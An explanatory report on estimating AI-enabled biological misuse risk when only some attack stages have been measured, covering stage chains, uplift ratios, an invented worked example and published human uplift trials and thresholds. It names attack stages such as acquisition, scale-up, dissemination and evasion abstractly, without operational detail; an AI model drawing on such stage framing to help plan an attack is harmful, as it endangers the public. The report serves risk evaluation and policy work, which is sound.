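# Estimating AI misuse risk when some attack stages have never been tested in human trials

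## Attack stages, uplift and the arithmetic of an end-to-end estimate

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will use AI systems to cause deliberate harm. For biological attacks, much of the evidence comes from human uplift trials, which compare how people with and without an AI system perform the same task. Some trials have participants do physical laboratory work while others only have them write plans, and one kind cannot substitute for the other. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between using AI to describe a biological design and carrying it out, especially for people without relevant expertise.

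No trial runs a whole attack. Researchers have mostly studied planning and laboratory work, which leaves some untested stages, meaning steps that an attacker must complete but for which no human uplift trial has produced a result. Many decisions nevertheless depend on the whole attack. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological risk, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which nobody can estimate from one laboratory task. Such a threshold requires an end-to-end estimate, which is the estimated effect of AI on the chance that an attempt succeeds at every stage. Anyone who makes one has to assume a value for each untested stage, and leaving a stage out of the calculation also assumes a value for it.

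### Why analysts treat an attack as a chain

In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis (2024) divides an attack into a planning and design phase and a physical execution phase, and each phase into steps, so that policymakers can see where a safeguard would act. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give estimators another reason to divide an attack this way. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they argue that a broad question such as "would this attack succeed?" makes an expert weigh many things at once, whereas a narrow question is easier to answer and to match with a test of one capability.

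The same paper describes two drawbacks of narrow questions. A list of specific steps will miss some routes that a broad judgement would have covered implicitly. Two experts may also picture different mechanisms at neighbouring steps, so that their combined estimate describes an attack that neither had in mind. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting an attack into smaller steps once an expert can estimate each one, and they leave out steps that an attacker does not strictly need.

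There is no standard list of attack stages. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find dangerous information, lists five. Anterola and colleagues started from those five, compared them with other biosecurity frameworks and arrived at six, naming the main kind of barrier at each.

| Five-stage list | Six-stage list | General content | Main barrier (six-stage list) |
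|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Ideation | Choosing and planning | Information |
| Acquisition | Acquisition | Obtaining materials | Physical, plus screening |
| Magnification | (no separate stage) | Producing a larger quantity | – |
| (no separate stage) | Enhancement | Changing the agent's properties | Tacit knowledge |
| Formulation | Formulation | Preparing the product for use | Tacit knowledge |
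| Release | Delivery | Dissemination | Physical and operational |
| (no separate stage) | Evasion | Avoiding safeguards and detection | Institutional |

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. The lists of stages differ in substance as well as in names. Not every attacker has to carry out enhancement, and evasion happens during the other stages, not after them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model for protein design, uses a chain of seven steps, starting with the intention to attack.

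### The product formula

Suppose an attack has $n$ necessary stages. Write $p_1$ for the chance of clearing the first stage, $p_2$ for the chance of clearing the second given success at the first, and so on. The chance of clearing them all is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n .$$

An attempt fails if any necessary stage fails, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues note that this is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly without assuming that the stages are independent. The product gives only the chance that an attempt succeeds, and a full risk model has separate terms for how many people try and how much harm a success does.

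Batalis warns that real steps can backtrack, repeat or occur in a different order. But Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), who use the same product formula for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that its terms need not follow the order in which attackers act. Repetition takes more care, because $p_i$ must be the chance of clearing a stage over the whole attempt, including retries. A procedure that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time. An AI system that only made people faster would therefore still raise $p_i$ by allowing more tries.

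Some stages can also be completed by more than one route. Anterola and colleagues treat acquisition and delivery this way, with any one route being enough. If two independent routes each succeed 30% of the time, an attacker able to try both succeeds 51% of the time, since both fail in only 49% of cases. An estimator who enters the figure for a single route therefore understates the attacker's chance of completing the stage.

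The phrase "given success at the first" matters because teams that clear the first stage may be better than average at the second. In an invented example, half of all teams are skilled and clear each of two stages 80% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and clear each stage 20% of the time. Half of all teams clear the first stage. Most of those are skilled, so 68% of them also clear the second, and 34% of all teams clear both. A fresh sample of teams tested only on the second stage would succeed 50% of the time, and using that rate instead of 68% would give an estimate of 25% for both stages.

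If an AI system raises the unskilled teams' success rate at the first stage to 80% but helps no one at the second, first-stage success across all teams rises from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. Success over both stages rises only from 34% to 40%, a factor of about 1.2, because many more unskilled teams now reach the second stage and fail there. To avoid this effect, Anterola and colleagues set each probability for a given tier of actor, such as a novice or an expert team, instead of averaging over everyone who might try. When the tiers are mixed, a stage's success rate can fall even though AI made nobody worse at it.

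Existing trials rarely provide conditional probabilities of this kind. OpenAI gave its participants one task for each of the five stages, but based each task on a different process and agent so that no participant would learn a complete pathway. Because of this sensible precaution, the study produced five separate sets of scores, which do not give the probability of completing one stage after another.

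### Baseline, uplift ratio and absolute increase

Uplift is the change in a person's chance of success from having the AI system rather than only the tools they would have without it. Others use the word more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use it. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties the word to harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, means improvement from one model version to the next. The paper also notes that "uplift" suggests a gain, although a trial may find no change or a loss. This report treats a loss as negative uplift.

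The baseline is the chance of success without AI, at one stage or over the whole chain. It can be defined in different ways. OpenAI's 2024 study compared GPT-4 users with people who had the internet and their prior knowledge. The company's later safety framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. The same AI system could show different uplift against these two baselines.

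The uplift ratio and the absolute increase both measure the change in success probability. The uplift ratio is the probability with AI divided by the baseline, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift. The absolute increase is the probability with AI minus the baseline, in percentage points. A rise from 5% to 10% is a ratio of 2 and an absolute increase of 5 points.

Relative and absolute uplift can rank actors in opposite orders. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), states and similarly resourced groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but a modest improvement for them may matter more in absolute terms. As an invented example, suppose a capable group's chance of success rises from 40% to 50% and a novice's rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. The novice's chance triples while the group's grows by a factor of only 1.25, but the group gains 10 percentage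 points and the novice gains 0.2.

Over a whole chain the difference between the measures becomes sharper. Write $b_i$ for the baseline at stage $i$ and $r_i$ for the uplift ratio there, so that success with AI at that stage is $b_i r_i$. Dividing the product with AI by the product without it gives

$$\frac{(b_1 r_1)(b_2 r_2)\cdots(b_n r_n)}{b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n} = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n .$$

Every baseline cancels. The end-to-end ratio is the product of the stage ratios, and someone who knows the ratio at an untested stage does not need to know how hard that stage was to begin with. Subtracting instead of dividing gives

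$$\text{absolute increase} = (b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n)\,(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n - 1),$$

and here every baseline stays in.

For biological attacks, those baselines are the weakest numbers in the calculation. Cyber analysts can check an estimate against breach reports and penetration tests. Anterola and colleagues observe that successful sophisticated biological attacks are effectively absent from the modern record, so stage baselines are estimates of how likely a given kind of actor would be to succeed if they tried, and there are no outcome data to correct them. A ratio avoids most of this problem, but its maximum still depends on the baseline. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a stage with a baseline of 50% cannot have a ratio above 2, however capable the AI system is.

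Small effects also accumulate when the ratios for each stage are multiplied. A ratio of 1.5 at every stage comes to 7.6 over five stages, 11.4 over six and 17.1 over seven. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* cites a related result by Sandberg and Nelson (2020), who showed that, if biological risk events and actors follow a power law, making several steps easier in effect shortens the chain. Estimators should therefore be wary of applying a typical "per-stage" ratio from one list of stages to another, because the same ratio gives a larger total when the attack is divided into more stages.

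Doubling the success probability of any one stage doubles the probability of success over the whole chain, whether that stage was easy or hard. Anterola and colleagues reason that even very large uplift at the informational stages may not raise overall success much while the physical stages remain very hard. They are right about the absolute increase, since a large multiple of a tiny number can still be small, but wrong about the ratio. The limiting stage, whose low success probability does most to hold down overall success, differs from the others in having more room to improve. A stage at 50% can at most double, while a stage at 5% could improve twentyfold.

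### A worked example

This report uses the example below throughout to compare methods. Its numbers are invented and describe no real group, agent or trial. They are round to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The example has four stages and assumes the attacker already has a plan. A laboratory trial has tested only one stage, laboratory production, where success rose from 5% to 10%.

| Stage | Baseline | With AI | Uplift ratio |
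|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 50% | not known | not known |
| Laboratory production | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Scale-up | 20% | not known | not known |
| Dissemination | 30% | not known | not known |
| Whole chain | 0.15% | not known | not known |

The end-to-end baseline is 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0015, or about one attempt in 670, and laboratory production is the limiting stage. Each stage's baseline is the chance of success given success at the earlier stages, for one fixed kind of actor. It already includes retries and alternative routes.

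With $r_A$, $r_S$ and $r_D$ for the unknown ratios at acquisition, scale-up and dissemination, the end-to-end ratio is

$$2 \times r_A \times r_S \times r_D .$$

Only the 2 comes from the trial. If the baseline for dissemination were 3% instead of 30%, the expression for the ratio would not change, but the end-to-end baseline would fall to 0.015%, and the absolute increase for any given ratio would be a tenth as large. A hypothetical end-to-end ratio of 3 would add 0.30 percentage points with the 30% dissemination baseline and 0.03 with the 3% one.

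An estimator has four options for the three missing ratios:

- Assume no help, which means entering a ratio of 1 at every untested stage.
- Ask experts, and enter an elicited prior: a probability distribution for the unmeasured quantity, obtained from them by a structured procedure.
- Compute best and worst cases, which replaces a single answer with bounds, values that the true quantity cannot exceed or fall below if stated assumptions hold.
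- Test the model alone, using a benchmark, graded answer set or agent task in which no human attempts the stage, and convert the score into an estimate of uplift.

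## What human trials have tested and what they have left out

In the worked example, a laboratory trial supplied one of the four uplift ratios. People making real estimates can also draw on laboratory trials, but their ratio is much less certain than the example's 2. None of the main published trials had anyone obtain controlled materials, scale up production or disseminate a product.

### Laboratory trials

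The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots) and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs were leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants received no training in techniques and no protocol, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

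The preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the actual success rate without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

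Results short of full completion look better for AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. To use more of this information, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and estimates a 1.42-fold increase in success at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the fact, because so few people had finished, and it deserves less weight than a registered comparison of the same precision.

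The pooled model also gives a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three core tasks, so an estimator can take at least three different laboratory ratios from one trial. For an end-to-end estimate I would prefer 1.32 to 1.42, because 1.42 describes a single task. Cubing 1.42 to cover three tasks gives 2.9, more than double the model's 1.32 for all three together. Cubing probably overestimates the ratio because the people who finish all three tasks are mostly more able and had less to gain from AI at each one. The intervals for all three ratios include both 1 and the worked example's invented ratio of 2.

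Hong and colleagues left acquisition and laboratory setup out of the trial. Participants had to choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and the organisers then gave it to them. This tested whether participants knew what to get. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the right materials about as often. The organisers also supplied inputs for the virus-production task, so participants never had to carry their own products through the whole workflow.

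*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes a smaller trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If AI made no difference, three or more of the four successes would still fall in the AI group about 26% of the time. The paper gives totals of four successes with AI and three without after a second attempt, but the control-group successes it describes add up to only two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the final totals harder to interpret.

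Both trials recruited novices, so their ratios are weak evidence about a trained team, which would start from a higher baseline and might use the same AI system differently.

### Written-plan trials

In one of the earliest comparisons, RAND had fifteen teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with an LLM as well. Graders found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (P = 0.64). Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the study in 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's 2024 study had 100 participants, half experts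 and half students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the study's result as at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy.

Anthropic found a larger difference in a trial reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the document that covers the models' safety tests. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. A control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reports as uplift of 1.70 and 2.53 times.

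Anthropic calls this a "bioweapons acquisition uplift trial", where "acquisition" means acquiring a weapon, a much broader task than obtaining materials. The card describes the task as making an end-to-end plan for synthesising a biological weapon and does not mention release. Secondary accounts that call Anthropic's trials "full chain" therefore overstate what this one covered, and those that call them "lab-only" are wrong about it, because the participants did only written work. Some of the confusion may come from a separate Anthropic study in which eight people did laboratory work, which Gupta and colleagues list as finding no evidence of uplift.

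The 2.53 is also a ratio of grades, so it should not be used in the product formula as a ratio of success probabilities. According to the system card, every participant's plan had critical failures. If a critical failure means the plan would not work, the success rate was zero in both groups and the uplift ratio is undefined.

Anthropic had decided that uplift of at least 5 times, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable. Because the control group scored 25%, even a perfect score with a model's help would be only 4 times the control score, a gain of 75 percentage points. No model could therefore have reached the 5-times threshold in this trial, or the 0.8 threshold if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic thought it was too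 close to that threshold to rule out meaningful help for people with basic technical training. It released the model with stronger protections, which it later described as a precautionary decision.

### The Threshold Exceedance Framework

Under their safety policies, developers assess whether a model gives "material" or "significant" help, and researchers have interpreted those words in different ways. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, published criteria meant to settle who should take part in a study, which parts of an attack it should cover and how large an effect must be to count.

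The framework requires a study to test a subset of seven elements, chosen according to the type of weapon: resource acquisition, production, weaponisation, delivery system, operational security, circumvention of defences and attack optimisation. Gupta and colleagues do not argue directly that a subset is enough. Their scoring rule comes closest to such an argument, because it counts a model as providing material uplift if a single measure improves by enough, even at only one element. A large enough improvement at production therefore establishes material uplift, whatever the results at delivery would have been. But if a study finds no such improvement, it can't rule out uplift, because the model might have helped with an element that the study skipped.

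The required improvement must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, which is 10 percentage points for a likelihood that runs from 0 to 100%. It must also appear both when people write a plan with AI from scratch and when they use AI to revise a plan they wrote without it. In the worked example, success at laboratory production rises from 5% to 10%. This doubles the chance of completing the whole chain but would fail the test because the rise is only 5 percentage points. The lower a stage's baseline, the larger the relative increase needed to meet a threshold set in percentage points.

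Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts for their own study across the four weapon types, about 140 of them for biology. The researchers assigned each participant a fictional attacker, an agent and a target. The biological plans had to cover acquisition, production (including scale-up), weaponisation, deployment, and self-protection and evasion. Technical and operational experts then graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and the biological plans gave the least cause for concern. For biological plans written or revised with AI, the technical experts put the average chance of successful delivery at 7% and the operational experts at 25%.

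This study is more useful for end-to-end estimates than its headline result suggests, because the experts were instructed to score each element as if every earlier one had succeeded. The product formula needs that conditional probability, and OpenAI's separate tasks could not provide it. The scores are still judgements about documents, and a gap between 7% and 25% for the same set of plans suggests that they depend heavily on who does the grading.

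### Planning a stage and carrying it out

A grader can check whether a plan names the right steps in the right order, but completing the stage also depends on the person's manual skill, their equipment and the other people they have to deal with. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios and says these trials leave out factors such as tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

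While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, researchers found that an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and audio repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. A grader who did not know the machine could find a written plan containing that instruction plausible. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a demonstration than to follow from text.

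Measured uplift also tends to be larger on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of novices solving biology problems on a computer, found that those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Some of its models were from the same mid-2025 generation as those Hong and colleagues tested, for which they estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. The tasks differed, and one study measured accuracy while the other measured completion, so the gap does not show how much uplift is lost between computer and laboratory, but it is a good reason not to apply a ratio from one kind of trial to the other.

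Written plans can sometimes understate what people could do. Someone who makes a mistake in a laboratory may notice it, ask the AI system what went wrong and try again, whereas a plan with the same mistake loses marks. Participants also have less time to correct mistakes in two days of writing than in eight weeks of practice. A written-plan trial can therefore fail to measure help with troubleshooting, which may matter a good deal to a persistent attacker.

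For these reasons a result about planning a stage leaves the stage itself untested. The table separates the two.

| Stage | People carried it out | People wrote about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | None | OpenAI |
| Acquisition | None (in Hong and colleagues, participants chose from a stocked inventory) | OpenAI; Gupta and colleagues |
| Laboratory production | Hong and colleagues; the Los Alamos pilot (parts of the work, with harmless substitutes) | Anthropic; Gupta and colleagues |
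| Scale-up | None | OpenAI; Gupta and colleagues, as part of production |
| Formulation | None | OpenAI; Gupta and colleagues |
| Dissemination | None | OpenAI; Gupta and colleagues |
| Evasion | None | Gupta and colleagues |
| Whole plan, graded at once | None | RAND; Gupta and colleagues |

The empty cell for ideation matters least, because choosing and planning are mostly done on paper. An estimator has to fill the remaining empty cells by some other method.

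### Why the gaps persist

Some of the missing trials would be crimes. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or acquiring biological weapons, and member countries must prohibit the same acts within their borders. No ethics board could approve a study in which volunteers carried out a real attack plan. Gupta and colleagues call this lack of execution an "irreducible property" of the research and argue that the field needs better proxies.

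A proxy task has to be safe for beginners to attempt. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* requires that the materials be harmless, along with anything a participant could plausibly make by getting the procedure wrong. The task should also resemble something a real attacker would need to do, and be hard enough that few people can complete it without AI, since otherwise the trial can't show uplift. The Los Alamos researchers found their own task too easy for the control group, and they expect that finding one both hard and representative would take an immense investment. They suggest making a realistic task harder, for instance by limiting the time.

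Using a harmless substitute works for laboratory production because harmless and dangerous organisms call for many of the same techniques. It works less well for acquisition, where much of the difficulty comes from controls on dangerous materials that do not apply in the same way to harmless ones. A trial that kept those controls in place would have volunteers trying to deceive real suppliers. A scale-up trial with a harmless organism is easier to imagine, though it would need larger equipment and more supervision. The more closely a substitute task matched real dissemination, the more the trial would resemble weapons testing.

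Secrecy makes it hard to tell how large the gaps are. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, and the US nuclear security agency that tests its models for nuclear and radiological risks gives the company only high-level findings. Governments or companies may have run unpublished trials on stages that appear untested in the public record. An advisory board weighed the risks of publishing the trial by Hong and colleagues before authorising publication, even though the trial used a harmless virus.

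Limited resources restrict even the trials that researchers could run safely. Hong and colleagues' trial scheduled almost 24,000 hours of participant time, and the result was still inconclusive. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Models also change before trials finish. OpenAI released GPT-5 partway through the eight-week trial, and the organisers added it for the remaining sessions.

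Few companies have paid for human uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists only Anthropic as having run one, though it does not count OpenAI's 2024 study. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and now focuses on whether a model could replace or speed up expert researchers. The reviewers want the company to run more evaluations with human participants. A developer that already assumes its models help novices has less reason to pay for a trial that measures how much they help, or at which stages.

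## Assuming that AI gives no help at an untested stage

The simplest way to fill the remaining gaps is to enter an uplift ratio of 1, which assumes that AI changes nothing at the untested stages. An estimator may do this deliberately, or unknowingly, by quoting a result from one stage as though it described a whole attack.

### The case for a ratio of 1

Scientists usually don't claim an effect until they have evidence of one, and there is little evidence about most stages of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2025) reviewed the public research up to early 2025 and found four studies of whether LLMs help people gather information or plan an attack. One did not compare LLMs with the internet. Two were the null results from RAND and OpenAI. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not make clear whether it was significant. The same consultancy,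 Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that linked access to information through LLMs to any later step of an attack.

They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but warned that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible and called for research on the whole chain, including access to materials and facilities. They did not propose a ratio of 1, but an estimator who accepts their standard of evidence has little basis for any other number. Errors in guessed ratios can also compound, because the ratios are multiplied together. In the worked example, a guess of 1.5 at each of the three untested stages would turn the measured ratio of 2 into 6.75, and the guesses would contribute more to the result than the trial.

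Since Peppin and colleagues wrote, the evidence has grown only at the laboratory stage. Even for that stage, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reported in December 2025 that there were still few public attempts to measure uplift.

Another argument for a ratio of 1 is that written advice does little to overcome physical barriers. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that an LLM can find obscure details and connect ideas from different fields faster than a literature search. But she argues that most of the difficult steps take laboratory skill, specialised equipment and an instinct for troubleshooting that people develop over years. She adds that seven steps with a 50% chance each leave less than a 1% chance of completing them all, so help with a few steps still leaves the odds extremely low. However, raising two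 of the seven steps to 75% would more than double the overall chance of success, from 0.8% to 1.8%.

Anterola and colleagues argue that hard physical stages limit the benefit of help at other stages. This is often called the weakest-link argument. If dissemination succeeds 1% of the time, no amount of help with planning or laboratory work can raise the whole chain's chance of success above 1%. Anterola and colleagues believe that the hardest stages are currently acquisition, formulation and delivery, where the barriers are physical or depend on tacit knowledge. The policy threshold they sketch for biological risk would count uplift only if it were concentrated at those three stages, since models already score near the maximum on tests of planning.

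The 1% ceiling in that example depends only on dissemination being hard, whereas a ratio of 1 requires that AI not make it any easier. The two claims often appear together, but one can be true without the other.

### A stage without uplift and a missing stage

In the worked example, entering a ratio of 1 at acquisition, scale-up and dissemination gives an end-to-end ratio of 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2. The chance of success rises from 0.15% to 0.30%, which is one extra success in about 670 attempts. Leaving those three stages out of the calculation also gives a ratio of 2, but a much larger increase in the chance of success.

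| Treatment of the three untested stages | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Absolute increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their baselines and enter a ratio of 1 | 0.15% | 0.30% | 2 | 0.15 points |
| Leave them out | 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points |

The ratios agree because the baselines cancel, but the increases differ because leaving out a stage means assuming that everyone clears it, with or without AI. The three missing baselines multiply to 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 3%, so leaving them out makes the increase about 33 times too large (1/0.03). This error doesn't show up in the ratio, but it inflates estimates of expected successes or deaths by the same factor.

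Anyone who uses a result from one tested stage to make a claim about whole attacks makes one of these assumptions without stating it. In the example, the claim that AI doubles an attacker's chance of success is true only if AI has no net effect at the other three stages. The claim that AI adds five percentage points to that chance is true only if those stages always succeed.

Null results raise the same problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* places the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues beside the computer-based study that found a fourfold gain in accuracy. Neither study covered the untested stages, so "AI makes novices four times as capable" and "AI doesn't help novices" are both poor summaries of AI's effect on a whole attack. Olvera writes that the laboratory trial showed no meaningful improvement in "end-to-end workflows". That is accurate if the workflow is the set of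 laboratory tasks, but a reader could easily take it to mean a whole attack.

### When the result is a lower bound

If AI does not reduce the attacker's chances at any untested stage, every missing ratio is at least 1. Their product is then also at least 1, so the true end-to-end ratio in the example is at least 2. This is why people often call the zero-uplift estimate conservative, meaning that it can only be too low. The bound holds whenever the product is at least 1, even if some of the ratios are lower. For example, ratios of 0.8 at acquisition and 1.5 at dissemination multiply to 1.2.

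The same product determines the size of the error. If the true ratio were 1.2 at each of the three untested stages, the end-to-end ratio would be about 3.5, and an estimate of 2 would be too low by a factor of 1.7. If it were 1.5 at each stage, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 3.4. If it were 0.8 at each stage, AI would have almost no effect on the chain as a whole, and the estimate would be nearly twice the true ratio.

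The bound also depends on the measured ratio being right. An estimator who took 0.79 from the laboratory trial and entered 1 for every other stage would conclude that AI makes attacks about a fifth less likely to succeed. An estimate that treats a measured ratio as a minimum should include the ratio's confidence interval.

**Misleading advice.** Bad advice from an AI system can lower someone's chance of success. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) quotes Joe Torres, one of the laboratory trial's authors, as saying that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later analysed transcripts from the trial and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Bad advice may do more damage at a stage that allows fewer retries than laboratory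 work. In the worked example, a fall in the chance of success at dissemination from 30% to 15% would cancel AI's entire benefit in the laboratory.

The transcripts also weaken part of the case for a ratio of 1. If wrong answers held novices back, and not only a lack of manual skill, then more accurate models could help them more, even with physical work. Models have become more accurate on at least one relevant test, SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives 43.8% as the leading score when the test was introduced, and Hindustan Times gives 55% to 61% for more recent models. A ratio set below 1 because of errors by mid-2025 models is therefore likely to go out of date.

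AI could also raise the chance that someone detects and stops the attacker. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) collects studies in which between 21% and 76% of lone attackers leaked something about their plans, depending on how broadly the researchers defined a leak. Someone who describes a plan to a commercial AI system creates another record of it, and the company may be monitoring for such plans. AI might equally help a careful attacker avoid mistakes, so its overall effect on detection is uncertain. Existing trials can't settle the question, because no one in them is trying to catch the participants.

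**Weaker people at the later stages.** The effect seen earlier with skilled and unskilled teams can also occur within one kind of actor, because people vary in ability. Suppose the 5% who succeed at laboratory production without AI complete both scale-up and dissemination 6% of the time, as in the worked example. With AI, another 5% succeed in the laboratory, but these less able people complete the two later stages only 3% of the time. The average success rate at those two stages falls from 6% to 4.5%, a ratio of 0.75, so the end-to-end ratio is 1.5 instead of 2. Misleading advice and detection can push the end-to-end ratio below 1, but this effect alone can't, because everyone who would have succeeded without AI still does.

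Righetti makes this kind of adjustment when he models a future AI system that is good at both laboratory coaching and operational planning. He assumes that the system's help with operations roughly offsets the lower average ability of the people it gets through the laboratory stage, so he leaves the success rate for operations unchanged. A ratio of 1 can therefore mean that two opposing effects offset each other, which needs different evidence from the claim that AI has no effect.

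### Whether the untested stages are the hardest

It is hard to learn from past attacks which stage is hardest. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the barriers to biological attacks as hard to identify, and AI's effect on them as even harder to determine. Successful attacks are very rare, but David Manheim, a researcher quoted in the article, attributes this partly to most people not wanting to commit terrorism. If few people try, the lack of successes is only weak evidence of where an attempt would fail.

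Anterola and colleagues rank acquisition, formulation and delivery as the binding stages, but they present this as a judgement about the structure of an attack, not a measurement. By contrast, many of the specialists whom Righetti interviewed thought that laboratory work was significantly harder than what he calls operational steps, which are obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, avoiding detection and dispersal. The interviewees disagreed about whether dispersal was a real challenge, and they stressed that lone attackers are often incompetent. Righetti estimates that a science graduate has about a 1% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work. His figures for the chance of completing the operational steps, given success in the laboratory, vary between 26% and 50% in different parts of his report.

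Righetti's survey of experts makes acquisition look harder than the interviews do. The median expert gave a science graduate about a 10% chance of succeeding at one acquisition task, even with no mandatory screening of orders. He treats this as a lower bound on operational success, partly because the question covered any graduate, not just those able to do the laboratory work. A large group of experts also gave much higher figures, and some of them cited private tests.

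A 10% chance of acquisition is low enough to be a substantial barrier, and AI could raise it considerably. It is still about ten times the 1% chance that the same survey implies for a graduate's success in the laboratory. Both the survey and the interviews therefore suggest that laboratory work is harder than acquisition, at least for novices, which is evidence against the view that the difficulty of acquisition is the public's main protection. Both sources may be out of date for the United States, which has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If the rules work, the baseline chance of acquisition will fall.

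Neither ranking covers scale-up properly, because neither Righetti nor Anterola and colleagues include it as a separate stage. Righetti studied individuals and very small groups trying to start an epidemic. The dispute between the rankings therefore doesn't cover the third of the gap in the worked example that comes from scale-up.

The effect of this assumption on an estimate depends on which stage is hardest. If it is laboratory work, as Righetti's interviewees thought, then trials have tested the stage that matters most, and any uplift they find there produces a larger absolute increase in overall risk. If the untested stages are the hardest, the absolute increase from laboratory uplift is small, but the possible error from entering a ratio of 1 is larger, because a stage with a low baseline has more room to improve. People who believe that dissemination is nearly impossible for a novice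 therefore have good reason to expect a low overall risk, but they should also be more worried about the lack of any measurement of AI's effect on that stage.

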